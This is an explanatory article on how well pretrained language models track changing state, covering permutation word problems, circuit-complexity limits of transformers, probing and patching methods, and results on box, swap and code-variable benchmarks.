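# State tracking in pretrained language models: permutations, entities and board games

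## What is state tracking, and why might a transformer find it hard?

State tracking is the task of working out the current condition of something from its starting condition and a list of changes. People do it when they follow a recipe or a shell game, and programmers do it when they work out what a variable holds at a given line. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, face the same task because a story, a piece of code or the record of a chess game rarely restates the whole situation. Researchers want to know whether models trained on general text and code can do this, over how many changes, and by what internal method. There is a theoretical reason to expect difficulty, since nearly all of these models are transformers, a kind of neural network that can take only a limited number of steps in sequence before it answers.

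The shell game is a small example. Three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row with a ball under A. Someone swaps the left and middle cups, which gives the order B A C, and then swaps the middle and right cups, which gives B C A. The ball is now on the right. The *state* is the full condition of the situation at one moment, here the order of the cups. An *update* is one change to the state, here a swap. The order of the updates matters, because making the same two swaps the other way round gives C A B, with the ball in the middle. The original two swaps also combine into one reshuffle that moves the left cup to the right end and the other two cups one place left. A person could apply this reshuffle without seeing the separate swaps.

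A *permutation* is a reordering of a fixed set of objects. Three objects have six permutations, which together form the set S3, and five objects have 120, which form S5. The *word problem* is the task of computing the single result of a sequence of updates. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses the word problem as its model of state tracking in general, and writes a permutation as a list of destinations. For example, 42315 sends the first of five objects to fourth place, leaves the second where it is, and so on. Applying it to A B C D E gives D B C A E. Applying 12534 next gives D B A E C. The single permutation 32514 has the same effect as those two in sequence.

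Permutations also have a *parity*. Any permutation can be built from swaps, and although different lists of swaps can produce the same permutation, their lengths are either all even or all odd. The permutation is called even or odd accordingly, so the two-swap cup example is even. Parities add up along a sequence, so counting the odd updates gives the parity of the final state without tracking any object. This rules out half of the possible answers, 60 of the 120 for five objects, but doesn't identify which of the remaining 60 is right.

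### Boxes, variables and chess moves

Puzzles about containers have the same form. *Entity tracking* is the usual name for reporting where things are, or what a container holds, after a text has described several changes. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, give this one: an apple is in box A and box B is empty; someone moves the contents of A to B, puts a book into A, then moves the contents of B to A. What is in A? They turn the story into assignments:

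- x0 ← {apple} and x1 ← {}, the two boxes at the start
- x2 ← x0 ∪ x1, box B after the first move
- x3 ← {}, box A once it is empty
- x4 ← x3 ∪ {book}
- x5 ← x2 ∪ x4, which is the apple and the book

Computer code needs no such translation because it already consists of assignments. In chess, the state is the position on the board plus a few facts such as whose turn it is, and each move updates that state.

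These cases differ in how much of the past still matters after an update. The line "x = 2" overwrites the old value of x, so a reader needs only the last assignment to x. A swap just rearranges the cups, so the ball's position still depends on every earlier swap, and a reader who misses one will usually get the wrong cup. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such tasks into four levels of difficulty, from constants to variables that trade values. Chess falls between assignments and swaps. The move "Nf3" puts a knight on f3 regardless of what was there, but the square the knight leaves depends on the earlier position.

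### What a transformer has to work with

A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, an attention step adds to each token's vector a weighted mix of information from that token and the tokens before it, and a small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is called a *hidden representation*. The transformer predicts the next token from the top layer's vector for the last token.

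Attention lets each position use information from all earlier positions at once, but a transformer can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. It has the same number of layers for five updates as for five thousand, and a result computed in one layer at one position is available to other positions only from the next layer up. Each step that depends on another's result therefore requires another layer. A 32-layer model that applied one update per layer could handle only about 32 updates.

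A recurrent network, an older design that has come back in new forms, keeps one stored state and revises it at each token. A text with n tokens brings n revisions, one after another, so the amount of sequential work grows with the text. That suits state tracking, provided that the revision rule is rich enough. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, stores a matrix S and revises it (leaving out a factor that fades old content) by

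S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

where k_t is a direction that the network computes from the current token, v_t is new content and β_t is the strength of the change. Take k = (1, −1)/√2, β = 2 and no new content. The bracket becomes the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the revision swaps two stored values. With β = 1 and the same k it can only average them. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, earlier work proved that Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 can solve the word problem for any system with finitely many states, S5 included, with one fixed network for all lengths.

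### Why five objects are harder than three

For transformers, the corresponding theory comes from circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit is a network of simple gates without loops, and theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives the two standard measures of a circuit, which are size (the number of gates) and depth (the length of the longest path from an input to the output). Depth is analogous to the number of layers in a transformer.

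The argument uses two complexity classes, as defined in *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026). TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and switches on when their weighted sum is large enough, which makes it good at counting. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. The rest of the argument depends on whether NC1 contains any others, which is an open question.

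Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that transformers with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC0, if the precision of their numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The bound depends on such assumptions, as the earlier results described in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) show. With "hard" attention, which attends only to the best-matching position, a transformer is limited to AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates and cannot compute parity. A later proof, for attention that can average over several positions, gave the bound of TC0.

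David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the S5 word problem is complete for NC1, which means that it belongs to NC1 and that any other problem in NC1 can be translated into it with little computation. Li and colleagues give simulating finite automata and evaluating Boolean expressions as examples of such problems. If a fixed-depth transformer could solve the S5 word problem at every length, every problem in NC1 would also be in TC0. So no such transformer exists unless the two classes are equal.

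Three cups escape this argument, because S3 lies within TC0. The reason is that a permutation of three cups comes apart into two things that a circuit can count. Any such permutation is a rotation of the row by k places (0, 1 or 2) followed, if its parity e is 1, by a reversal of the row. A reversal changes the direction of all later rotations, so the total rotation over a sequence is

k_1 + (−1)^(e_1) k_2 + (−1)^(e_1+e_2) k_3 + … (mod 3)

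and the row ends up reversed if the total number of reversals is odd. A circuit can compute every sign in the sum at the same time, by counting the odd updates before each position, and then add up the terms. The number of stages stays the same however long the sequence is. Four objects allow a longer decomposition of the same sort. With five it fails: the 60 even permutations of five objects do not break down into pieces that a circuit can simply count. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves a general version for an idealised transformer whose attention averages over the best-matching positions. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the finite state-tracking problems that this transformer can solve at all lengths are exactly the ones built from overwriting and counting.

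Most specialists believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody has proved it. *Applicative theories can count* (2026), a logic paper from November, lists their separation among the open problems. In the same month Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, but Lance Fortnow judged in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it offers no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) describes proving super-polynomial lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth two, with no restriction on the weights, as a major open problem. As of December 2026, the theorem about transformers and S5 is therefore still conditional on TC0 and NC1 being different.

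### How many layers are enough, and how many are necessary

This obstacle applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers, and letting the number of layers grow slowly with the input length removes it. Composing permutations is associative, so the grouping does not matter, and a0a1a2a3 equals (a0a1)(a2a3). A transformer can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, doubling the length covered each round. A thousand updates take ten rounds and a million take twenty. Liu and colleagues (2023) and Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) used constructions of this type, known as the associative algorithm, to show that depth proportional to the logarithm of the length is enough.

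Fagnou and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of attention layers a transformer needs for entity tracking. They draw a graph of the assignments in a puzzle, with an arrow from each variable to every variable computed directly from it. If the longest path in the graph has d arrows, the transformer needs at least ⌈log2(d + 1)⌉ attention layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the apple-and-book puzzle, the longest path has two arrows, such as the path from x0 to x2 to x5, so the minimum is two layers. The bound depends on the length of the longest chain of dependence, not the number of sentences, so it is low for a story with a hundred updates to a hundred unrelated boxes.

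They tested the bound on small transformers trained from scratch. Each input had 128 numbers in 16 blocks of eight. The first block held random values, and every later block held shuffled pointers to the block before it. The model had to follow the pointers back from each position. The longest chain had 15 links, which puts the predicted minimum at four layers. One layer reached 49.9% accuracy, two reached 77.6% and three reached 90.9%. Reaching 100% took four or five layers. The shallow models presumably did as well as they did because chains that start in the early blocks are short. A modified attention step that sums over paths of every length solved the task with a single layer.

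The experiment fits the theorem well, but the theorem makes the strong assumption that one attention layer can connect only variables with a direct arrow between them. Without that assumption, fewer layers can be enough to track parity, which is whether a count is even or odd. Flipping a light switch a thousand times creates a chain of a thousand dependent states, so the formula requires ten layers. But the final position depends only on whether the number of flips is even, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs an idealised eight-layer transformer that does this kind of counting at any length. The logarithmic bound is best read as a bound on following a chain link by link, since it does not apply where the updates allow a shortcut.

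### What the theorems leave open

The TC0 result concerns one fixed model across all lengths, so it does not give a length at which any particular model fails. A large enough fixed network can always track state over a limited range of lengths. If each round of pairing took one layer, 32 layers would cover more than four billion updates, so the TC0 result does not explain why a model of that depth goes wrong after twenty swaps.

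A model may also fail to learn a method that its architecture allows, because training has to find the right weights. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that transformers trained directly on the task failed to generalize to longer sequences, even when each variable was assigned a value once and kept it, a case that transformers can handle in theory. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what a given model does at practical lengths, and they are easy to misread without knowing two facts about their set-up.

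The difficulty also depends on whether the model may write before it answers. The limit on sequential steps applies when a model must give the final state at once. A model that produces *written steps*, also called chain of thought, writes intermediate results as text and reads them back as new tokens, each of which passes through all the layers. For the cups, it could write "B A C", then "B C A", then "right". Each line requires only the previous line and one update, much as in a recurrent network, so the amount of sequential work grows with the amount of writing. A model can therefore score high with written steps and low without them.

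The other is how the model acquired its ability. A model that is only *pretrained* has learned from general text or code and is given just a prompt, so its score reflects what it learned from general training. A *fine-tuned* model is a pretrained model that has been trained further on the task. A model trained *from scratch* has trained only on the task, and its results are evidence about what the architecture can learn. Evidence about one kind of model does not necessarily apply to another. Li and colleagues, who study models trained or fine-tuned on permutations, point out that fine-tuning sometimes reuses mechanisms learned in pretraining, and they offer their findings as a possible account of how ordinary models track state. That is a reasonable guess, but a mechanism in a fine-tuned model could also have come from the fine-tuning itself.

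### Looking inside: probes and activation patching

A model's answers don't show how it computed them, so researchers also examine its hidden representations. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from these representations. To build one for the cup game, a researcher runs the model on many sequences of swaps, records the hidden representations after some layer, and trains the probe to predict the order of the cups from those vectors. The probe's accuracy on new sequences shows whether it can read the order from the representations. Researchers usually keep the probe simple, often linear, because a powerful one could compute the order itself from representations that only record the swaps. Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

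*Activation patching* tests for use. The researcher takes a clean input, such as the two swaps from the beginning, which leave the ball on the right, and a corrupted input with a different first swap. If that swap exchanges the left and right cups, the order ends as C A B and the ball is in the middle. The researcher then runs the model on the corrupted input, replaces some of its hidden representations with those from the clean run, and checks whether the answer moves from "middle" towards "right". Li and colleagues measure the movement with

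(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

where LD is the log-probability of the clean answer minus the log-probability of the corrupted one. Suppose that LD is 4 on the clean run, −4 on the corrupted run and 2 after patching: the measure is 6/8, or 0.75. A value near 1 means that the replaced vectors carried what the model needed to give the clean answer, and a value near 0 means that replacing them made no difference. By repeating the test layer by layer, with all positions up to some point replaced together, a researcher can follow how information about early updates travels to the end of the sequence.

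Patching also has a limitation, because it replaces whole vectors. It can show that the answer depends on a vector, but not which information in the vector mattered. A vector that changes the answer might encode the full order of the cups, only the position of the ball, or only the first swap in its original form.

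## How well do pretrained models track objects moved between boxes?

Much of the evidence on entity tracking in pretrained models comes from puzzles about boxes. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced the version that later studies reuse. Each puzzle describes seven numbered boxes that hold up to three objects each, followed by up to twelve updates. An update puts objects into a box, takes them out, or moves them to another box. The prompt contains a short instruction, two worked examples (one with no updates and one with six) and the puzzle. The model then completes a statement of what the boxes contain.

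One of their items has five updates:

1. The glass goes from Box 6 to Box 4.
2. A gift goes into Box 5.
3. The guitar goes from Box 2 to Box 6.
4. Some milk goes into Box 4.
5. The mirror and the sheet come out of Box 3.

The model reads only the starting contents and the updates, which take the form of commands such as "Put the gift into Box 5". It has to work out the last column of this table for itself:

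| Box | At the start | After the five updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | painting | painting |
| 1 | bell | bell |
| 2 | guitar | nothing |
| 3 | egg, mirror, sheet | egg |
| 4 | chemical | chemical, glass, milk |
| 5 | disk, wire | disk, wire, gift |
| 6 | glass, knife | knife, guitar |

The question here is about Box 6, and the correct answer is the guitar and the knife. The model can list the objects in any order, but one missing or extra object makes the answer wrong.

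### Why only changed boxes count

In this item, a model could ignore all five updates, repeat the starting contents and still be right about Boxes 0 and 1. A model that tracks nothing will therefore score high on a test where most questions are about boxes whose final contents match their starting contents.

In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas trained probes on hidden representations from T5 and BART, two earlier language models, after the models had processed text about someone pouring and draining beakers of coloured liquid. The probes correctly identified the contents of about three quarters of the beakers. Kim and Schuster later found that 62.7% of the beakers in the data had the same contents as at the start. Another 24.9% had been emptied, which can be inferred from a single instruction to drain the beaker. Probe accuracy was 86.8% on these easy cases and 3.1% on the rest.

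They therefore group the box questions by the number of updates that affected the queried box, which is usually much smaller than the total number of updates in the text. They also separate boxes whose final contents differ from their initial contents from those whose contents end up the same, because a box can lose an object and get it back.

Other design choices block other ways of answering without tracking. The objects are random everyday nouns, so it doesn't help to know where things usually end up. No update simply empties a box. The worked examples and the test items never start with the same number of objects in each box, which prevents a model from fitting new nouns into an old answer. A model also has to beat a random baseline, which picks up to three objects from those that share a clause with the box. The baseline shows how far mere association between a box and nearby words would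 get. Three variants of the test go further:

- The worked examples use different objects and phrasing from the test item, for instance containers with letters in place of numbered boxes.
- Some updates move the whole contents of a box without naming any object.
- Several objects share a name, such as a red guitar and a blue one, and an update mentions only "the guitar". Its meaning depends on which guitar is in the box at that moment.

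These controls deal with copying and word association fairly well, but the basic version still allows one shortcut. Every update names the objects it affects, so an object is always wherever its last mention puts it. Each object therefore behaves like an overwritten variable rather than a cup in a series of swaps. The variant with unnamed contents removes this shortcut, since the tea in Box 2 can move to Box 6 without the word "tea" appearing again.

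### The first results

Kim and Schuster ran the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 tests in January 2023, and the results are now mostly of historical interest. They also tested two sizes of Flan-T5, with 250 million and 3 billion parameters, which had been trained to follow instructions but not on the box task. Flan-T5 mainly repeated the starting contents, so it did well on boxes whose contents were the same at the end and got almost all the others wrong. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, also tended to repeat the starting contents, and did so less accurately as updates accumulated.

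Only GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) consistently beat the random baseline on changed boxes. Its accuracy fell as more updates affected a box, but was still above 25% after seven. Different wording in the worked examples lowered its accuracy slightly once a box had changed more than twice. With unnamed contents or ambiguous names, it still beat the baseline after a few updates, but its advantage soon shrank. We would expect roughly this from a model that relies partly on last mentions, although these variants are also harder in other ways. GPT-4 did considerably better than GPT-3.5 on the basic test and both harder variants, with the same decline as updates accumulated.

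The GPT models did worse when the prompt asked for the contents of a single box than when they listed the contents of all seven in one answer. The entries for earlier boxes may have served as written intermediate steps for the later ones.

After fine-tuning on the puzzles, T5 answered new ones of the same kind almost perfectly. The same network trained from scratch mostly answered that the box was empty, so pretraining helped. But the fine-tuned skill was narrow. A T5 model that had seen at most two updates per puzzle answered more than 45% of longer puzzles correctly, but fell to the random baseline when the wording also changed. These results don't show that T5 could track boxes before fine-tuning.

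### What the mistakes look like

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal how an answer goes wrong. *Can You Follow Me?* (Yang and Ettinger, 2023) examined this step by step in the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Its puzzle has ten boxes and ten keys. At each step someone opens a box and takes a key, which permanently changes two of 20 true-or-false facts. The prompt gave a few steps with complete answers, then more steps without them, after which the model had to list all 20 facts.

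With two worked steps, ChatGPT got 92% of the individual facts right, but only 22% of its lists were entirely correct. With five, it got 95% of the facts and 36% of the lists right. Each list has 20 facts, so if mistakes were independent, about 19% (0.92^20) and 36% (0.95^20) of the lists would be entirely correct. A high score on individual facts is also easy to get, because a model that copied the last complete list and ignored the next step would still get 18 of the 20 facts right.

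Accuracy fell as the steps went on. One possible reason is that the state itself gets more complicated, with more open boxes to remember. Yang and Ettinger tested this by leaving out the early steps and starting from the state those steps would have produced. The share of perfect lists rose from 22% to 46% with two worked steps, and from 36% to 60% with five. So the number of steps matters in its own right, at least with ordinary names for the facts. (When random strings replaced the names and there were five worked steps, the gain was only from 52% to 54%.)

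They then compared the answers before and after each step. Their classification comes to this:

| Did the step change the fact? | Answer before | Answer after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | right or wrong | right | correct update |
| Yes | right or wrong | wrong | missed update |
| No | right | right | correct fact kept |
| No | right | wrong | invented update |
| No | wrong | wrong | retained error |
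| No | wrong | right | accidental correction |

Most of the growth in errors came from facts that the step had not affected, although correct updates also became rarer. Invented updates and retained errors both rose quickly, and the share of correct facts that stayed correct fell much more than the share of correct updates. Accidental corrections also became more common, so some right answers were luck. Each fact had only two possible values, so any change to a wrong fact corrected it.

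Yang and Ettinger attribute this to poor memory for earlier states. That fits the pattern of answers but may not be the cause. A transformer can use the whole text each time it answers, so its answer after the fifth step need not build on its answer after the fourth. An "invented update" could be a discrepancy between two separate attempts to work out what the boxes contain.

They also reversed the meaning of the answer format, so that "OPENED(BOX-3)=False" meant that someone had opened the box. With this and a similar reversal in the wording, the share of perfect lists dropped to between 0% and 20%, while accuracy on individual facts stayed between 69% and 90%. ChatGPT evidently relied in part on the usual meaning of the notation. The drop is weaker evidence about tracking, because a model could follow every step correctly and still make mistakes when translating the result into the reversed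 code.

### Does training on code help?

Unlike GPT-3, GPT-3.5 was trained on a large amount of code, and some versions were also trained on human feedback. To separate the effects of code and feedback, Kim and Schuster compared six GPT models. The three trained on code did better, including one trained without human feedback, while feedback without code did not have this effect. But OpenAI had disclosed little about these models, not even the size of GPT-3.5, so other differences could explain the results.

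Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with pairs of open models. Each pair consists of a base model and a copy of it that was trained on additional code. They used the basic boxes test and forced every answer into the right format, because smaller models often left boxes out. The table gives the percentage of boxes for which the model listed exactly the right contents. It stops at five updates because only 135 of the 5,012 questions concern boxes with six or seven.

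| Model | 0 updates to the box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Code Llama 7B | 91 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77 | 25 | 16 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Code Llama 13B | 96 | 61 | 33 | 25 | 20 | 22 |
| Llama 2 70B | 99 | 72 | 44 | 31 | 22 | 25 |
| Code Llama 70B | 99 | 77 | 54 | 47 | 41 | 37 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 72 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 97 | 58 | 34 | 24 | 19 | 18 |
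| Gemma | 96 | 46 | 14 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| CodeGemma | 91 | 54 | 22 | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| Random baseline | 41 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 9 |

The gains from code training were large for DeepSeek and for the 13B Llama model (13 billion parameters). The 70B Llama 2 was already good at single updates, and its code version did better on boxes with several updates. Llama 2 7B and Gemma gained little, and even their code versions were at or below the baseline on the harder questions. The amount of code may explain part of the difference between the DeepSeek and Llama 2 pairs at 7B, since DeepSeek-Coder trained on 2 trillion additional tokens and Code Llama on 500 billion.

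Some of the improvement is in copying rather than tracking. With no updates, a model only has to copy the starting contents, and in these cases DeepSeek rose from 72% to 97% and Llama 2 7B from 66% to 91%. Better copying can't explain Llama 2 70B's improvement, because that model copied almost perfectly without the extra code.

Additional training on mathematics helped much less. A version of the original Llama 7B trained further on arithmetic scored 5.9% on boxes with at least one update, against 4.3% for its base model, and both were below the baseline. Mistral mostly got worse after training on worked mathematics problems. Adding mathematics training to code training brought small gains, for example from 45.5% to 47.9% at 34 billion parameters. Tuning for chat or instructions helped the base models, especially small ones. Llama 2 7B's accuracy after one update, for example, rose from 5%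 to 36%. The same tuning had mixed effects on code models. DeepSeek-Coder lost accuracy, but the instruction-tuned Code Llama 70B was the best model in the study, scoring 64.9% on boxes with at least one update.

Each code model started from the weights of its partner, so the difference between them must come from the later training. That training added code, but it also added to the total amount of data. Separating the two effects would take a third model trained on an equal amount of additional ordinary text, which the study didn't include. The mathematics models are the closest substitute, but as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some of them had far less additional data, and the one with 120 billion tokens of mathematics had trained on code first. General training data also usually includes code, so the base models had probably seen some already. The result is good evidence that a large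 amount of additional code improves scores on this test, but it doesn't show that code is necessary, or what a model learns from it. Kim and Schuster's suggestion that writing correct programs requires keeping track of variables is plausible but still a conjecture.

### Newer models and other kinds of text

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Code Llama 13B and Gemma 2 2B on the boxes data, this time without worked examples. The two smaller models handled single updates, and Llama 3.1 70B did well enough on several updates for the team to use it to study those cases. They mainly studied how the models track objects internally. They found that the models gather the relevant facts when they reach the question, and that this method fails in some situations, absent from the original test, where objects have been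 removed.

Another doubt about the boxes test is that its language is unnatural. A list of seven boxes and twelve commands resembles a program more than a story, which might be why code helps. For *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short stories about someone tidying a room. In one, a woman puts a key into a basket, notices a photo there, moves the key to a box and then moves the photo to a bag. The hardest stories have four objects and four locations. The question is always where one object ended up.

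One study gave base models two continuations of a story, one consistent with it and one not, and checked which the model assigned a higher probability. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The Pythia models rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. They reached human level at 410 million, far below the size that the boxes studies had suggested. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect at every level of complexity. Replacing the objects with nonsense words, or with things like a volcano or happiness, changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, so the models were not just relying on familiar pairings such as keys and boxes.

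The comparison with humans is welcome, but "human level" needs some qualification. The 48 participants had at most 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer, and they averaged 79.3% on the two-choice questions. Kim and Schuster had argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, as a transformer in effect can, and they had no trouble with the box task under those conditions. The two-choice format also makes small models look more capable than they are, since base models scored no better than chance when they had to name the location. In some of the published examples, the wrong continuation mentions a container that has not appeared in the story, so a model could reject it without tracking anything.

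The stories also require an easier kind of entity tracking than the boxes test. The last sentence about the key answers "Where is the key?", whereas answering "What is in Box 6?" requires listing every object that went in and has not come out. Small models can therefore succeed on the stories and still fail on boxes. Their success doesn't show whether training on code is necessary, because Pythia's training data included code, as Drożdż and Heilbron point out.

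A benchmark from July 2026 goes in the other direction and makes the situations more complicated. Sar, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation*, wrote 100,847 questions about people handling objects in twelve everyday settings, such as offices, hospitals and restaurants. They call the benchmark MCST. It has five levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 4–8 |
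| Objects | 3 | 5–10 |
| Actions | 3–5 | 12–25 |
| Share of actions that do not happen | none | about 40% |
| Positions to track | none | 10 × 10 grid |

The actions that do not happen are the most distinctive part. "Emma does not place the book on the shelf" names a person, an object and a place, like an ordinary update, but does not change the state.

Sar and colleagues tested 14 models with prompts that included no written steps. Even the strongest model scored below 35% at level 5, while people scored 97.3% at level 1 and 86.7% at level 5. Higher levels make every part of the task harder at once, so a low score at level 5 could reflect trouble with the grid as much as with the objects. Negation on its own reduced accuracy by 23–32%.

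Accuracy fell by about 43% between the first and last levels, with hardly any variation between families of models. This uniformity is surprising because size and training made a great difference in the boxes results, so the finding calls for some caution and would be worth replicating by another group. The effect of negation does fit the earlier error analysis. A model that puts the book on the shelf despite the negation has invented an update, a kind of mistake that became more frequent with each step in ChatGPT's answers in 2023.

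## How well do pretrained models follow long sequences of swaps and assignments?

In the basic boxes test, a model can always find an object's current location from the last mention of that object. This shortcut is no longer reliable when people swap objects with each other, because a swap can move an object without naming it.

The best-known test of this kind is in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that Suzgun and colleagues chose in 2022 because language models had not beaten the average human rater on them. Several people each hold one object and make as many swaps as there are people, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The model has to identify what one of them holds at the end. The versions have three, five or seven swaps, so guessing would average about 23% accuracy. Three models from 2022 scored near chance when they answered directly and between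 53% and 85% when they wrote out steps first, as Hou, Jiang and colleagues report in *WMIP* (2026). But the task is a poor way to measure how accuracy depends on length, because it stops at seven swaps and the longer versions also have more people and objects.

### Up to ten updates

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, kept the number of people at three and varied the number of updates from zero to ten. They prompted GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Llama 3 with an instruction, one solved example and the problem, and did no fine-tuning. There were three tasks:

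- **HandSwap:** Three people hold an apple, a banana and nothing, and pairs of them swap. What does one of them hold now? Guessing gives 33%.
- **LinearWorld:** Three people stand in a line and swap places. Is one of them to the left or the right of another? Guessing gives 50%.
- **Lights:** Five switches control the lights in three rooms. Switch 1, for instance, turns room A on and room B off. After a series of presses, is the light in one room on or off? Guessing gives 50%.

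The differences between the tasks are clearest for Llama 3 70B. Each percentage comes from 50 sequences, so gaps of a few points mean little.

| Task | Prompt asks for steps? | 0 updates | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandSwap | no | 100 | 100 | 58 | 32 | 24 |
| HandSwap | yes | 100 | 100 | 72 | 82 | 62 |
| LinearWorld | no | 100 | 82 | 54 | 66 | 52 |
| LinearWorld | yes | 96 | 86 | 88 | 90 | 84 |
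| Lights | no | 100 | 96 | 90 | 88 | 68 |
| Lights | yes | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

When it wasn't asked to work step by step, the model could track one swap, but its accuracy soon fell to near chance as the number of swaps grew. It did much better on Lights, where it was still 88% accurate after five presses. Each press sets a light to on or off regardless of its previous state, so Lights involves assignments rather than swaps.

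GPT-4o scored at least 90% on every task at every length, whether or not it was asked to show its steps. Its answers got longer as the number of updates grew, with a correlation of 0.85 when it wasn't asked for steps and 0.91 when it was. It was evidently writing out its work in both conditions, so the scores don't show that it could track ten swaps internally.

Writing out the steps often made little difference for the weaker models. With written steps, GPT-3.5 got 84% on HandSwap after one swap, 47% after two and 36% after ten. Rezaee and colleagues found in the answers that models often collected all the updates about one person and tried to work through those separately from the rest. In one case, Llama 3 8B wrote that person B had swapped with person B.

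That habit works when the updates are moves. In a variant of LinearWorld, people walk a number of steps to the left or right, and A's final position depends only on A's own moves. If A starts at 1 and moves 7, 4, 5 and 2 steps to the right, A ends at 19. A swap puts A where the other person was standing, which depends on that person's earlier swaps. When not asked to work step by step, Llama 3 70B got 88% right after ten moves and 56% after ten swaps. Only the moves involve arithmetic, so we'd expect them to be harder if calculation were the main difficulty.

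Surprisingly, adding two more people to the line didn't lower the scores. This is because a random question about five people is often about a pair whose order has not changed, so a model can answer it from the starting positions. After two swaps, Llama 3 70B answered 86% of random questions correctly, but only 56% of questions about pairs whose order had changed. Kim and Schuster had found the same problem with questions about boxes that nobody had touched.

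### Four levels of difficulty in code

Ten updates is still a short sequence. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the StateBench benchmark on 3 November 2026 to test state tracking over long texts. The announcement, *StateBench* (Wiggers, 2026), gives the example of a mystery novel in which John hands Mary a knife just before a murder, so a reader who misses the handover will suspect the wrong person.

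The accompanying paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, distinguishes four levels by the kind of update that they allow:

| Level | Typical update | What determines the final value of x |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | `let x = 4`, set once and never changed | its first value |
| aperiodic | `x = 4`, and later `x = 2` | the last assignment to x |
| soluble | `x = x + 5` | the last plain value and every addition since |
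| general | `x, y = y, x` | the whole history of whatever value is now in x |

The names come from algebra. In an r-trivial system, once the state changes, it can never return to an earlier one, just as a constant can't become unset. In an aperiodic system, repeating an update eventually stops having any effect. For example, running `x = 2` twice is the same as running it once. But if the numbers wrap around at 10, repeating `x = x + 5` returns x to its starting value after every second update, so the system has a period. A soluble system can be built from overwriting and this sort of circular counting. The general level includes every system with finitely many states, such as permutations of five objects. Each level contains the ones before it.

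The levels are hard to compare fairly because a text full of swaps could also differ from a text full of constants in length or number of variables. The benchmark therefore generates one sequence at the general level and rewrites it three times. The source sequence mixes swaps with plain new values, and each swap goes through a spare variable, as in many programming languages. Here is a made-up example with two variables, a and b, and a spare one, t. Additions wrap around at 10, so 7 + 6 gives 3.

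| | General | Soluble | Aperiodic | r-trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a=3, b=7, t=1 | a=3, b=7, t=1 | a=3, b=7, t=1 | a=3, b=7, t=1 |
| 1 | t = a | t = t + 2 | t = 3 | t = 1 |
| 2 | a = b | a = a + 4 | a = 7 | a = 3 |
| 3 | b = t | b = b + 6 | b = 3 | b = 7 |
| 4 | a = 5 | a = 5 | a = 5 | a = 3 |
| End | a=5, b=3, t=3 | a=5, b=3, t=3 | a=5, b=3, t=3 | a=3, b=7, t=1 |

Lines 1 to 3 of the general version swap a and b by copying values between variables. The soluble version replaces each copy with an addition that gives the same result, and the aperiodic version replaces each copy with the resulting value. These three versions change the same variables at the same points and end in the same state. In the r-trivial version, every line just sets a variable to its initial value again. If a model gets the aperiodic version right and the general one wrong, it probably failed because the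 general version required it to work out the values.

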